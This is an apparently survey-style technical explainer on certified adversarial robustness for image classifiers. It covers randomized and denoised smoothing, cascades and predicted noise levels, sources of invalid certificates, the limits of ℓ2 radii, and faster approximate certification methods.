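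1. Start with the largest σ and take a vote.
2. If a class gets more than half the votes, return it and stop.
3. Otherwise, repeat with the next smaller σ.
4. If no class has a majority at any level, abstain.

An image that is easy to recognise under heavy noise gets the large certified radius that heavy noise allows, while a harder image moves to a lower noise level, where the classifier is more accurate.

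#### The guarantee for a cascade

An attacker can change the cascade's answer in two ways. They can take away the winning class's majority at the level where the cascade stopped, or give another class a majority at a higher noise level that the cascade had passed over. The certified radius therefore has to cover both:

$$R = \min\left\{\sigma_k\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A),\; \min_{j>k,\; c\neq A} \sigma_j\,\Phi^{-1}(1-p_{j,c})\right\}.$$

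Here $k$ is the level where the cascade stopped with class A, and $p_{j,c}$ is the share of class $c$ at a noisier level $j$. In practice, the defender uses a lower bound on $p_A$ and upper bounds on the other shares.

Suppose that for a picture of a cat, no class gets a majority at σ = 1.0, where "dog" leads with 40% of the votes. At σ = 0.5, "cat" gets 90%, which on its own would give a radius of 0.64. But a perturbation of norm 0.25 could give "dog" a majority at σ = 1.0, so the cascade's radius is only 0.25. If "dog" led with only 20% at σ = 1.0, it would take a perturbation of norm 0.84 to give it a majority, and the cascade's radius would be 0.64.

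If "dog" had 60% at σ = 1.0, the cascade would stop there and return the wrong class, and adding lower noise levels could not correct the error. Jeong and Shin measured how often each kind of error occurred on CIFAR-10. At σ = 1.0 alone, 43.8% of images failed because no class had a clear majority, and 7.6% failed because the wrong class had a majority. The cascade reduced the first figure to 5.0% but nearly doubled the second, the rate of confident errors, to 14.5%. Total errors fell by more than half.

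#### Fine-tuning the denoiser for the cascade

To reduce confident errors, Jeong and Shin fine-tune the diffusion model with two extra losses. The Brier loss is the squared distance between the classifier's probabilities for a denoised image and the correct label. It applies unless the classifier confidently picks a wrong class. The anti-consistency loss applies when two noisy copies of an image get the same wrong label. It keeps one prediction fixed and makes the other less certain, so that the votes spread across classes and the cascade moves on to a lower noise level.

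In a three-level CIFAR-10 cascade, the Brier loss raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 21.7% to 26.8% but lowered it at radius 0 from 80.5% to 77.6%. Using both losses gave 25.0% at radius 1.0 and 79.6% at radius 0. The method leaves the ordinary classifier unchanged, and Jeong and Shin suggest that it would also suit classifiers available only through a public service. But training the denoiser this way requires a gradient through the classifier, so customers of such a service would need a surrogate classifier.

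#### Results for cascades on ImageNet

The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet for a ViT with an unsmoothed accuracy of 85.2%, using 10,000 noisy copies.

| System | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 78.8% | 61.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.5 | 65.8% | 52.2% | 38.6% | 23.6% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0 | 30.6% | 25.8% | 20.6% | 17.0% | 12.6% |
| Cascade of 0.25 and 0.5 | 75.0% | 52.6% | 39.0% | 22.8% | 0% |
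| Cascade of all three | 69.0% | 42.4% | 26.6% | 19.0% | 14.6% |
| All three, fine-tuned denoiser | 72.5% | 44.0% | 27.5% | 19.9% | 14.1% |

Jeong and Shin emphasise the improvement from 30.6% to 72.5% at radius 0, but 30.6% is a weak baseline because Carlini and colleagues reached 60.0% at the same noise level with a larger classifier. The three-level cascade also certifies fewer images than σ = 0.5 alone at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5.

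The two-level cascade offers a better trade-off. Compared with σ = 0.5 alone, it raises certified accuracy by nine points at radius 0 and lowers it by less than one point at radius 1.5.

When the cascade abstains, the defender can return the ordinary classifier's answer. With the fine-tuned denoiser and 100 noisy copies, this gave the three-level cascade an accuracy of 83.2%, two points below the unsmoothed classifier. But an attacker can force an abstention even inside the certified radius, and would then face an undefended classifier. A system that needs the certificate to hold should therefore report the abstention.

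### Predicting a noise level for each image

A cascade always stops at the largest σ at which one class has a majority, which may not give the largest radius. For the image at the start of this section, it would stop at σ = 1.0 with a radius of at most 0.52, although σ = 0.5 would give 0.64. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* instead trains a second network to predict the best σ for each image.

#### Why σ cannot vary freely

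The theorem of Cohen and colleagues assumes that the noise added to the original image and to the attacked image has the same standard deviation σ. If σ depends on the input, the attacker's change to the image may also change σ. A certificate computed from votes at σ = 0.5 does not cover the votes at σ = 1.0, where the attacked image might get a different label.

Even a small change in σ matters in high dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 image, the norm of the noise is about 55.4σ and varies by only about 0.7σ between draws. If σ rises by 5%, the typical norm rises by almost four times that variation, and the two noise distributions overlap by only about 6%. The worst possible base classifier could then give the attacked image almost any label, even if the perturbation were tiny. On a 224-by-224 image, a 1% change in σ leaves an overlap of less than 1%.

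According to *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Súkeník and colleagues (2022) showed that proofs based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma allow σ to vary only within narrow limits from input to input. Jeong and Shin note that some earlier methods with input-dependent noise gave invalid certificates. Misusing input-dependent noise is one of the few mistakes in choosing σ that make a certificate false rather than just smaller.

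#### Keeping σ constant near each image

The theorem applies again if σ is constant near the image. Suppose the rule for choosing σ gives the same value everywhere within a distance $R_\sigma$ of the image. Within that distance, the system behaves exactly like an ordinary smoothed classifier with that σ, for which the theorem gives a radius $R_c$. The answer therefore cannot change within a distance $\min(R_\sigma, R_c)$ of the image.

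The defender still has to prove that σ is constant near the image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* does this by smoothing the network that chooses σ.

1. Add noise at a fixed level, at least as large as any σ the network can choose, and denoise each copy.
2. Let the network vote on a σ from a short list, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The vote gives both the choice and the certified distance $R_\sigma$ within which it cannot change.
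3. Run ordinary denoised smoothing with the chosen σ to get the class and its radius $R_c$.
4. Return the class and the smaller of the two radii.

Each vote can fail, so the defender divides the allowed error α between them. With 10,000 copies and α = 0.001, the division lowers the maximum certified radius from about 3.20σ to 3.17σ.

#### Training the network that chooses σ

The training labels come from certifying each training image at every σ on the list, using only 100 noisy copies to save time. Picking the wrong σ matters much more for some images than for others. An image with certified radii of 0, 1.6 and 0 at the three noise levels loses its certificate if the network picks the wrong σ, while one with radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 loses only 0.1.

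*Dual Randomized Smoothing* therefore uses soft labels, which give each σ a target probability proportional to the exponential of its radius. The targets are about 14%, 71% and 14% for the first image, and 32%, 36% and 32% for the other. It also trains the network to choose the same σ across noisy copies, because an unstable choice makes $R_\sigma$ small. Afterwards, the defender can fine-tune the ordinary classifier on images denoised at the chosen noise levels.

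#### Results compared with a fixed σ

The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet with the BEiT classifier.

| System | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 for every image | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0 for every image | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Predicted σ, unchanged classifier | 67.8% | 54.6% | 40.4% | 28.0% | 15.6% |
| Predicted σ, fine-tuned classifier | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |
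| Cascade with fine-tuned denoiser | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* reports gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% over the cascade at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. These are relative gains, equal to 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8 percentage points.

A fixed σ of 0.5 did better than the predicted σ at every radius up to 1.5, even though its classifier had no fine-tuning. The same pattern holds on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, where the fixed σ certified 49.5% of images and the fine-tuned dual system certified 45.3%. But the dual system also certifies some images at radii too large for σ = 0.5.

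For ImageNet at radius 2.0, the cascade is the better choice. It certified more images than σ = 1.0 at every radius in the table, including 19 percentage points more at radius 0. On CIFAR-10, the dual system certified slightly more images than the cascade at radius 2.0 (6.7% against 5.3%), but six percentage points fewer at radius 0.

The dual system's network sometimes picks a poor σ, and even a good choice is of limited use if a small perturbation could change it. The system took 22.6 seconds on average to certify a CIFAR-10 image, compared with 14.1 for a fixed σ and 20.2 for the cascade. The cascade's time varies more, reaching 42.2 seconds for an image that needs all three levels.

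The same theorem allows the defender to use a different classifier for each σ, for example one fine-tuned for small radii and one trained for large ones. The network then selects between these classifiers. In CIFAR-10 tests, using better classifiers for each σ improved the combined system.

### Guiding the denoiser with a privacy budget

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* changes how noise is added instead of choosing between noise levels. Ordinary denoised smoothing gives the diffusion model a single noisy copy of the image, while the adaptive method, ADDS, spreads that information over many denoising steps.

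1. Start from pure noise, which contains nothing of the image.
2. Let the diffusion model predict a clean image.
3. Move the prediction part of the way towards the real image. In the experiments, this was 80% or 90% of the way.
4. Mix the result with the current noisy image, add fresh noise, and repeat.
5. When the steps have used up the allowed information, finish without looking at the real image again.

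The fresh noise in step 4 limits what each step reveals. Four independent views of an image at σ = 2.0 contain as much information as one at σ = 1.0, because their average has half the noise. In general, views at levels $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ equal one view at σ when

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \sum_i \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

This accounting comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much a random output can reveal about a small change in its input, here the attacker's perturbation. A privacy filter adds up what the steps have revealed and stops the guidance before the total exceeds the budget of 1/σ². This works even when the noise at one step depends on earlier results. The certified radius is then the same as for ordinary smoothing at level σ.

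The printed pseudocode starts the budget at 1/σ, but the proof requires 1/σ². For σ above 1, the larger budget would reveal more of the image than the certificate allows. This may be only a typo, but if the experiments followed the pseudocode, the certified radii would be too large. Anyone using the method should check which value the code uses.

#### Results for ADDS

The table gives results for the BEiT classifier on 250 ImageNet images. "Certified" means certified accuracy at radius 0. In the last row, one-shot denoising replaces the unguided steps at the end.

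| Method | Clean, σ = 1.0 | Clean, 1.5 | Clean, 2.0 | Certified, σ = 1.0 | Certified, 1.5 | Certified, 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary one-shot denoising | 69.6% | 55.2% | 46.8% | 62.0% | 38.4% | 26.8% |
| ADDS | 68.8% | 58.0% | 47.6% | 58.8% | 40.8% | 27.6% |
| ADDS with five inner votes | 68.8% | 57.2% | 46.8% | 60.4% | 46.8% | 32.0% |
| ADDS with one-shot finish | 70.0% | 60.0% | 48.0% | 61.2% | 44.8% | 31.2% |

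At σ = 1.0, guidance had no clear benefit. At σ = 1.5, ADDS with a one-shot finish raised clean accuracy by 4.8 points (12 images) and certified accuracy by 6.4 points. Each figure has a standard error of about three points, so these gains are promising but need a larger test.

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* attributes the pattern to the image the model has when the budget runs out. That image contains less noise than a single noisy view would, because the diffusion model has supplied some of the detail. At high noise levels the added detail helps the classifier, though it may also change the apparent class, for example by turning a blurry dog into a sharp cat. At σ = 1.0, the one-shot denoised image is usually clear enough without the added detail.

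#### Why more votes can lower clean accuracy

With five inner votes, the method finishes the denoising five times for each set of guidance noise and counts the most common class as one vote. At σ = 1.5, this raised certified accuracy by six points (15 images) but lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points (two images). At the same noise level, DensePure gained 5.6 points in certified accuracy and lost 2.8 in clean accuracy. At σ = 1.0, clean accuracy did not change for either method.

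Inner votes strengthen whichever class leads for a given noise draw, which helps on easy images but can hurt on hard ones. Suppose the right class gets all the results for 20% of the noise draws. For the other 80%, it gets 25% of the results, one wrong class gets 45%, and the rest are spread over many classes. Without inner votes, the right class leads overall, 40% to 36%. With five inner votes, the wrong class wins about two thirds of the draws in the 80% group and leads overall, about 54% to 41%.

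These images had no certificate to lose, because no class had a majority. Clean accuracy therefore falls while certified accuracy rises. Inner votes suit a defender who needs certificates, but a defender who only wants the most accurate answer has no reason to use them.

### A procedure for choosing σ

The defender should begin with a required radius $r$ and a limit on the loss of clean accuracy. Certifying that radius requires the winning class to have a share of at least Φ($r$/σ). The table gives this share without allowing for sampling error.

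| Required radius | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 59.9% |
| 0.5 | 97.7% | 84.1% | 69.1% |
| 1.0 | 99.997% | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 2.0 | out of reach | 99.997% | 97.7% |

Even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies cannot establish a share of 99.997% at α = 0.001, so those combinations are unattainable too. Choosing the noise level then takes six steps.

1. Rule out every σ that is too small for the radius. With 10,000 copies, σ must be above about $r$/3.2, and with 100,000 copies, above about $r$/3.8. Values close to these limits certify only images with nearly unanimous votes.
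2. List several values above the limit. With a diffusion model, values such as 0.35 or 0.7 need no new training, although most papers test only 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0.
3. Run each value on a few hundred labelled images that will not be part of the final test, with about 1,000 noisy copies each. Record clean accuracy and the share of images on which the right class reaches Φ($r$/σ).
4. Discard every σ that loses too much clean accuracy. Of those left, choose the one that certifies the most images at the required radius.
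5. Check the accuracy of each class at that σ. If an important class does much worse than the others, try a smaller value.
6. Certify a fresh test set at the chosen σ and publish its certified accuracy at every radius.

In the ImageNet results of Carlini and colleagues, σ = 0.25 is the right choice for a defender who needs a radius of 0.5 and accepts a loss of at most ten points of clean accuracy. It gives 82.8% accuracy at radius 0 and 71.1% at radius 0.5. For a radius of 1.0 and a loss of at most 12 points, σ = 0.5 just qualifies, with 77.1% at radius 0 and 54.3% at radius 1.0. If the limit at that radius were eight points, none of the three values of σ would qualify, and the defender could try one between 0.31 and 0.5.

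Only σ = 1.0 works for a radius of 2.0, and it lowers accuracy by 28.6 points. A cascade is worth testing because it kept more accuracy at radius 0 than a fixed σ of 1.0 in both sets of ImageNet experiments. If the cascade also loses too much accuracy, the defender has to improve the denoiser or the classifier, or accept a smaller radius.

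## Checking whether a certificate is sound and what it covers

A certified accuracy is only as reliable as the code that computed its radii. Someone who receives such a claim has to check that each radius follows from the theorem and covers the attacks they care about.

### Discarding poor samples before the vote

A denoiser sometimes returns a poor image, so a defender may want to discard the noisy copies on which the classifier is unsure and take the vote among the rest. This usually raises the winning class's share of the vote, but the ordinary radius formula is not valid for a share calculated from only the remaining votes, as Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) explain in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*.

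Suppose the defender discards 90% of the noisy copies, and 90% of the rest are labelled A. Then only 9% of all noisy copies are both kept and labelled A. The theorem limits how much the probability of a fixed event, such as "kept and labelled A", can change when the image is perturbed. Class A's share of the kept copies is that probability divided by the probability of being kept, and a perturbation can change both.

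A small example shows how this produces a false certificate. The "image" is a single number, −0.1, and σ is 1. The classifier labels negative values "dog" and positive values "cat", with more confidence farther from zero. The defender keeps a noisy copy only if the classifier's confidence is above 90%, which happens when the copy's value is below −1 or above 1.

1. A noisy copy falls below −1 with probability Φ(−0.9), or 18.4%, and above 1 with probability Φ(−1.1), or 13.6%. The defender discards the other 68%.
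2. "Dog" therefore gets 57.6% of the surviving votes.
3. The ordinary formula turns this into a radius of 0.19.
4. At the value 0, only 0.1 away, the two classes are tied. At 0.01, "cat" wins. The certified interval contains the decision boundary.

A stricter filter makes the error larger. If the defender keeps only copies below −3 or above 3, about 0.3% survive, and the classifier labels 66% of those "dog". The formula then gives a radius of 0.41, although the boundary is still 0.1 away. Khilji and colleagues prove that no formula based only on σ and the class shares among surviving copies can give a positive radius that is valid for every filter.

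#### Repairing the certificate with joint probabilities

The repair is to count every noisy copy in the denominator and treat "discarded" as one more possible outcome. If $s_A$ is the probability that a copy is kept and labelled A, and $s_B$ is the same for the runner-up, the radius is

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(s_A) - \Phi^{-1}(s_B)\right).$$

In the example this gives (−0.9 + 1.1)/2 = 0.1, exactly the distance to the boundary. The system's answers stay the same, because dividing every class's probability by the same number does not change their order, but the radius does change. For the class with 90% of the surviving votes, or 9% of all copies, the radius at σ = 0.5 falls from 0.64 to 0.25 if all the other surviving votes go to one class.

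To compute this from a finite vote, Khilji and colleagues choose the class from a small sample and then draw a new, larger sample. They compute a lower bound on $s_A$ and two upper bounds on the same quantity for the strongest competitor. One upper bound comes from counting each competitor's votes, and the other from the share of copies that were neither labelled A nor discarded. They use the smaller upper bound and split the allowed error α among all the bounds. A defender who instead draws until a fixed number of copies have been kept needs a different statistical bound, because the total number of draws is then random.

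Some methods that reject samples already certify joint probabilities correctly. According to Khilji and colleagues, Sheikholeslami and colleagues did this from the start in their 2022 method, which combines denoised smoothing with sample rejection.

#### The error in released code

Khilji and colleagues found the invalid calculation in the published image code of AuditVotes, a certified defence from 2026. They ran its CIFAR-10 network with σ = 0.25 and 10,000 noisy copies per image, keeping only copies that the network classified with more than 90% confidence. They also used CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set with the same classes. The table shows the accuracy at radius 0.5 under each calculation.

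| Calculation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of surviving votes (invalid) | 60.1% | 44.1% |
| Joint probabilities | 32.0% | 17.5% |
| No filter | 39.2% | 24.0% |

They then searched for attacks on 128 images chosen without looking at the network's output. For 12 of these, they found a different answer inside the claimed radius and confirmed it with fresh samples, which showed that those radii were false and not just unproven.

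The same network certified more images at this radius without the filter than it did with the filter and the valid calculation. When Khilji and colleagues compared nine confidence thresholds on separate data, they also got the best results without filtering. For most defenders, the simplest repair is to keep all the copies.

Khilji and colleagues prove that the ordinary formula is still valid for any filter that keeps a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The region a confidence filter keeps is rarely convex, because the filter keeps confident copies of several classes and discards the uncertain ones between them.

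Discarding images inside the base classifier also leaves the certificate sound, as long as every noisy copy still yields one vote or counts as rejected. For example, DensePure denoises each noisy copy 40 times, and a defender could ignore the worst of those 40 images. FT-CADIS discards images only during training, so its certificates remain sound too.

### Reused votes and predictable noise

The probability of error can rise above α when the same votes are used to choose the class and to certify it. An auditor who has only one batch of votes can still compute a valid radius by dividing α among the classes, as the full formula requires, and bounding all their probabilities at once.

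Repeating the procedure causes a similar problem. If someone certifies an image ten times and publishes the largest radius, the probability of error can approach 10α. Certifying each image at several noise levels and keeping the largest radius is a different mistake, because it makes σ depend on the input.

The noise also has to be unpredictable. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) state the usual assumption that the defender draws fresh noise for every query and the attacker does not know it when choosing the perturbation. Researchers often fix the random seed so that others can reproduce their results. If a public service did the same, an attacker who learned the seed could search for an image that fails on those draws, and α would no longer limit the risk.

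### Rounding in floating-point arithmetic

The theorem assumes that pixel values and noise are real numbers, but a computer stores them with limited precision, which is finer for numbers near zero. A noisy value near 0.1 could come from a pixel value of 0 with noise near 0.1, or from a pixel value of 1 with noise near −0.9. In the usual 32-bit format, the gap between neighbouring numbers is eight times smaller near 0.1 than near −0.9. The last digits of the sum can therefore reveal the original pixel value, which ideal Gaussian noise would have hidden.

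A classifier that used those digits could classify two images differently even though their noisy copies should be almost indistinguishable. Khilji and colleagues cite a 2023 paper on this problem, Voráček and Hein's *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*. It constructs an example with a certified radius of 1.26 but an adversarial perturbation of size 0.8, and also produces false certificates on CIFAR-10. Voráček and Hein fix the problem by sampling the noise in a way that remains exact at limited precision. This takes about as long as the usual method and gave matching certificates for the standard classifiers they tested.

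Fixing the rounding is therefore unlikely to reduce the certified accuracy of ordinary networks by much. But an auditor cannot rule out the problem by recomputing radii from vote counts, because the error arises earlier, when the computer adds the noise. Khilji and colleagues acknowledge that they controlled the rounding when turning counts into radii, but not when generating noise or running the network.

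### What an ℓ2 radius covers

A sound certificate covers changes to one input whose Euclidean length is below the radius. Much of the research on attacks uses a different limit, the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value. A common budget is 8/255, or eight of the 256 levels. If the attacker changes all 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture by that much, the ℓ2 norm is

$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 12.2.$$

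Carlini and colleagues report ImageNet results up to a radius of 3.0, where they certify 13.1% of images. Certifying a radius of 12.2 with 100,000 noisy copies would require σ of at least 3.2, and their accuracy had already dropped to 60% at σ = 1.0.

On ImageNet, an ℓ2 radius of 3.0 guarantees that the answer will not change if every value in the image shifts by just under 2/255. The gap between certified radii and the usual budget of 8/255 is smaller for CIFAR-10, whose images have only 3,072 values. A shift of 8/255 in every value of a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, and FT-CADIS certifies 23.5% of images at radius 1.5. Robustness to 8/255 therefore requires very different ℓ2 radii on the two datasets, and an ℓ2 certificate on ImageNet does not support a claim of it.

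These certificates also do not cover rotated pictures, tampering with the training data to plant a hidden trigger, or theft of the model.

α applies to each certificate separately, so false certificates accumulate in a busy service as they do over a test set. An attacker can also submit the same image repeatedly and get fresh noise each time. If each attempt had the full 0.1% chance of a false certificate that α = 0.001 allows, 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of producing at least one. A busy service should therefore use a smaller α, which reduces the radii only slightly.

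### Do certificates make a system secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, argue that today's certificates may provide more "security theater" than security. Their main point is that an attacked image can also have a certificate. Suppose a clean image lies 0.42 from a flat decision boundary. At σ = 0.5, the right class gets 80% of the vote and the certified radius is 0.42. An attacker then moves the image a distance of 1.0 straight across the boundary. The attacked image lies 0.58 beyond it, so the wrong class gets 88% of the vote and the radius is 0.58. The defender sees only the attacked image, which has a larger certified radius than the clean one.

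Researchers avoid this problem because they certify clean test images whose correct classes they know. A practitioner using a deployed system doesn't know the correct class or whether someone has altered the image. Cullen and colleagues conclude that practitioners can now get reliable information only from the absence of a certificate.

Cullen and colleagues add that certified radii can help attackers. A certificate rules out adversarial perturbations smaller than its radius, so an attacker who knows the radius can search only among larger ones. The researchers therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. They also worry that a company that believes its model is "certified" will neglect other protections.

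#### What defenders of certification can answer

The strongest reply is that a certificate protects against attackers with a known limit. If nobody can change an image by more than 0.5, and the image that arrives has a certified radius above 0.5, then the original image lies inside that radius and would have received the same prediction. The defender still cannot tell whether an attack took place, but an attack cannot have changed the prediction. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe the standard use of a certificate as accepting the prediction if the received image is certified at the required radius and abstaining otherwise. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction is constant under this condition, so their claim that a certificate provides no inherent security is too strong.

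In the example above, the attacker needed a change of 1.0. A defender who assumed a limit of 0.5 would have accepted the attacked image, because its radius was 0.58. The value of the certificate so depends on whether the assumed limit is realistic, and usually nothing forces a real attacker to stay below 0.5. A limit is easier to justify when another part of the system restricts the attacker's changes, or when a person would reject a visibly altered image.

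The objection that reporting the radii helps attackers is weaker. The guarantee does not depend on secrecy, and an attacker with a copy of the model can compute the radii anyway. A public service can still withhold them without affecting the guarantee.

Cullen and colleagues agree that a partial improvement is still an improvement, but expect the word "guarantee" to mislead people who do not know the conditions. This is a reason to state the norm, the radius and α beside every claim, but not an argument against certification itself. They also recommend shared, openly audited code, following the example of OpenDP, a software project for differential privacy. Research on differential privacy had also run into rounding errors and floating-point attacks.

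### Tests on tasks other than classification

Segmentation, depth estimation and image retrieval do not produce a single class, so the usual majority vote does not apply to them directly. In *Beyond Classification*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025) tested how well these tasks work on denoised images. They denoised each image in one step with a published diffusion model, then passed it to DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, with a small additional network trained for each task. They report accuracy and resistance to attacks but no certified radii.

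The tests used timesteps 10 and 396. These correspond to σ of about 0.02 and 1.0, assuming the usual noise schedule for this kind of diffusion model and the usual conversion of pixel scales. The table gives results on unattacked images for the smallest DINOv2 model. Higher is better except for depth, where the figure is an error.

| Task and dataset | No denoising | Low noise | High noise | Loss at high noise |
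|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, PascalVOC (accuracy) | 94.9% | 95.5% | 80.6% | 15% |
| Segmentation, PascalVOC (overlap with true regions) | 79.3% | 79.0% | 61.3% | 23% |
| Retrieval, Revisited Oxford (average precision) | 84.5% | 83.8% | 62.0% | 27% |
| Depth, NYU-Depth (error) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 44% more error |

Low noise barely reduced performance. High noise did more damage to segmentation, retrieval and depth than to classification, probably because these tasks depend more on exact shapes and details. In one example, the denoiser removed a boat from the picture and the resulting segmentation was empty. Larger DINOv2 models did not solve the problem, and the largest had 57% more depth error with high-noise denoising. Belousov and colleagues report a loss of 14% to 33% on the other three tasks, but the largest such loss in their results for clean images is 27%.

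#### Attack tests

The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 3/255, so the perturbation's ℓ2 norm could be as large as 4.6. The table shows classification accuracy on PascalVOC under four of these attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the step-by-step gradient search described at the start. SIA also transforms the image at random during the search, so that the perturbation works under more conditions.

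| Attack | No defence | Low-noise denoising | High-noise denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ignoring the denoiser | 0.0% | 46.3% | 79.4% |
| SIA, ignoring the denoiser | 0.4% | 2.2% | 79.4% |
| PGD through low-noise denoising | 0.0% | 0.0% | 79.8% |
| PGD through high-noise denoising | 93.3% | 93.1% | 64.5% |

Low-noise denoising gave no protection against attacks computed through the denoiser. High-noise denoising seemed almost immune to attacks designed for other settings, but an attack computed through the high-noise denoiser lowered accuracy from 80.6% to 64.5%. Belousov and colleagues write that attacks through high-noise denoising fail whatever the defence, but their own figures contradict this. The attack that lowered accuracy to 64.5% used one noise draw at each of its 50 steps, so averaging over many draws might lower accuracy further.

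None of these accuracies is a certified accuracy. Even a unanimous vote of 100,000 noisy copies could certify a radius of only about 0.09 at σ = 0.02 and 3.8 at σ = 1.0, both below the largest perturbation norm these attacks can reach.

#### Certificates for other outputs

A certificate for these tasks must define what counts as an unchanged answer. For segmentation, the defender could take a separate vote for every pixel. A 224-by-224 picture has 50,176 pixels, so at α = 0.001 up to about 50 pixel certificates per image could be false on average. To certify the whole picture, the defender would have to divide α by the number of pixels. For depth and retrieval, the defender could certify the features that the later networks use, as Xia and colleagues do with averaged features. But their guarantee of a minimum similarity does not by itself limit the error in a depth map.

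### The cost of certification and faster methods

Zhang and colleagues needed 553 seconds for one-shot denoising of 10,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet picture. The copies are independent, so a defender can split the work across many processors, but the total computation stays the same. Many systems would therefore certify a test set once and answer live queries with about 100 copies, without computing a certified radius. The certified accuracy of such a system does not guarantee any particular live answer.

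#### Stopping early

Some methods draw fewer copies and keep the ordinary guarantee. A confidence sequence is a statistical bound that holds at every sample size at once, so the defender can stop sampling as soon as the votes are decisive. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that a method of this kind by Voráček (2024) reduced the time per CIFAR-10 image from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds. For a noise-trained network, certified accuracy at radius 1.0 was 22.0%, compared with 21.8% for the usual procedure. Early stopping is the safest way to save time because it changes neither the smoothed classifier nor the meaning of α.

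#### Laplace-bridged smoothing

Lin and colleagues' own method avoids noisy copies almost entirely.

1. Run the network once on the original image.
2. Approximate the network near that image by a linear function, and calculate how Gaussian noise would spread its output scores.
3. Replace the resulting distribution of class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to one.
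4. Draw 100,000 samples from that distribution, which takes little time, and count how often each class comes first.
5. Put the Clopper–Pearson bound for the winner into the ordinary radius formula.

This took 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small, low-cost computer, the time for a compact network fell from 691 to 1.4 seconds.

The bound in step 5 covers only the sampling error in step 4, not the approximation errors in steps 2 and 3. The linear approximation assumes small noise, but at σ = 0.5 the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a norm of about 27.7, the distance from a black image to a mid-grey one. Lin and colleagues prove that the Dirichlet distribution is close to the one it replaces when the scores vary little, but they do not subtract the remaining error from the radius. The linear function also differs between images, but the theorem requires the same base classifier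 for the original and the attacked image.

The reported results suggest that the approximation is poor. For a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, ordinary sampling at σ = 0.5 certified 8.4% of images at radius 0, while the Laplace-bridged method gave 85.4%. These figures would be close if both methods were measuring the same smoothed classifier. At radius 0.5, the Laplace-bridged method gives 81.1% for a network with no defensive training, although attacks of that size often reduce the accuracy of undefended classifiers to near 0%. Until someone attacks the system inside its stated radii, these numbers are best treated as fast estimates rather than certificates.

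#### Proxy certificates

Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the guarantee for each image with one that holds on average. Their method, ProxC, approves an image if the classifier's confidence on one noisy copy is above a threshold. To set the threshold, they run the full certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images. ProxC can wrongly approve an image only if it lacks a full certificate, so they choose the lowest threshold at which such approvals are rare enough.

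The result limits false approvals, in which the system approves an altered image although the alteration has changed the answer. Over many future images, the average share of false approvals is at most a chosen level, which was 5% in the tests by Zargarbashi and colleagues. This limit applies only to the average, whereas the 0.1% error of an ordinary certificate applies to each image. Some classes may therefore have a higher rate, and an attacker who can choose which images to submit may concentrate on those. The limit also requires calibration images that resemble the clean images the system will receive. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using the method for monitoring, auditing large datasets, or deciding which images need the full certificate.

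The method works best at small radii. To allow for an attacker, it has to hold the measured rate on clean images below

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.05) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

At σ = 0.5, this limit is 2.7% for a radius of 0.14, 0.4% for 0.5 and 0.08% for 0.75. The calculation adds one false approval as a safety margin, so with 500 calibration images the measured rate can't be below 1/501, or 0.2%. That is above the limit for radius 0.75, so no threshold can qualify and ProxC certified nothing there. A version that draws 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image reaches that radius.

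In a pipeline with a diffusion denoiser and a BEiT classifier, ProxC lowered certified accuracy from 55.2% to 47.0% at radius 0.25 and from 51.6% to 34.0% at 0.5. Zargarbashi and colleagues also tried running the full certificate on every image that did not pass ProxC. This recovered the lost certificates but saved much less computation.

#### Deterministic certificates

A different approach limits how quickly the network's output can change. If changing the input by a distance $d$ changes the output by at most $Kd$, then $K$ is a Lipschitz bound. For a two-class network that outputs one number $f(x)$ and classifies by its sign, the certified radius is $|f(x)|/K$, because no shorter change can bring the output to zero. An output of 0.3 with $K = 1$ therefore gives a radius of 0.3. The defender runs the network once, and the certificate has no error probability α.

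Multiplying the bounds of all the layers gives a valid $K$ for the whole network, but for an ordinary network this $K$ is so large that the radii are tiny. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) therefore built the network from operations that never increase distances, such as rotations in feature space and shifts of the image. They also developed a faster way to train these layers and scaled the design to between one and two billion parameters. A defender has to train such a network from scratch, so the method cannot protect an existing classifier.

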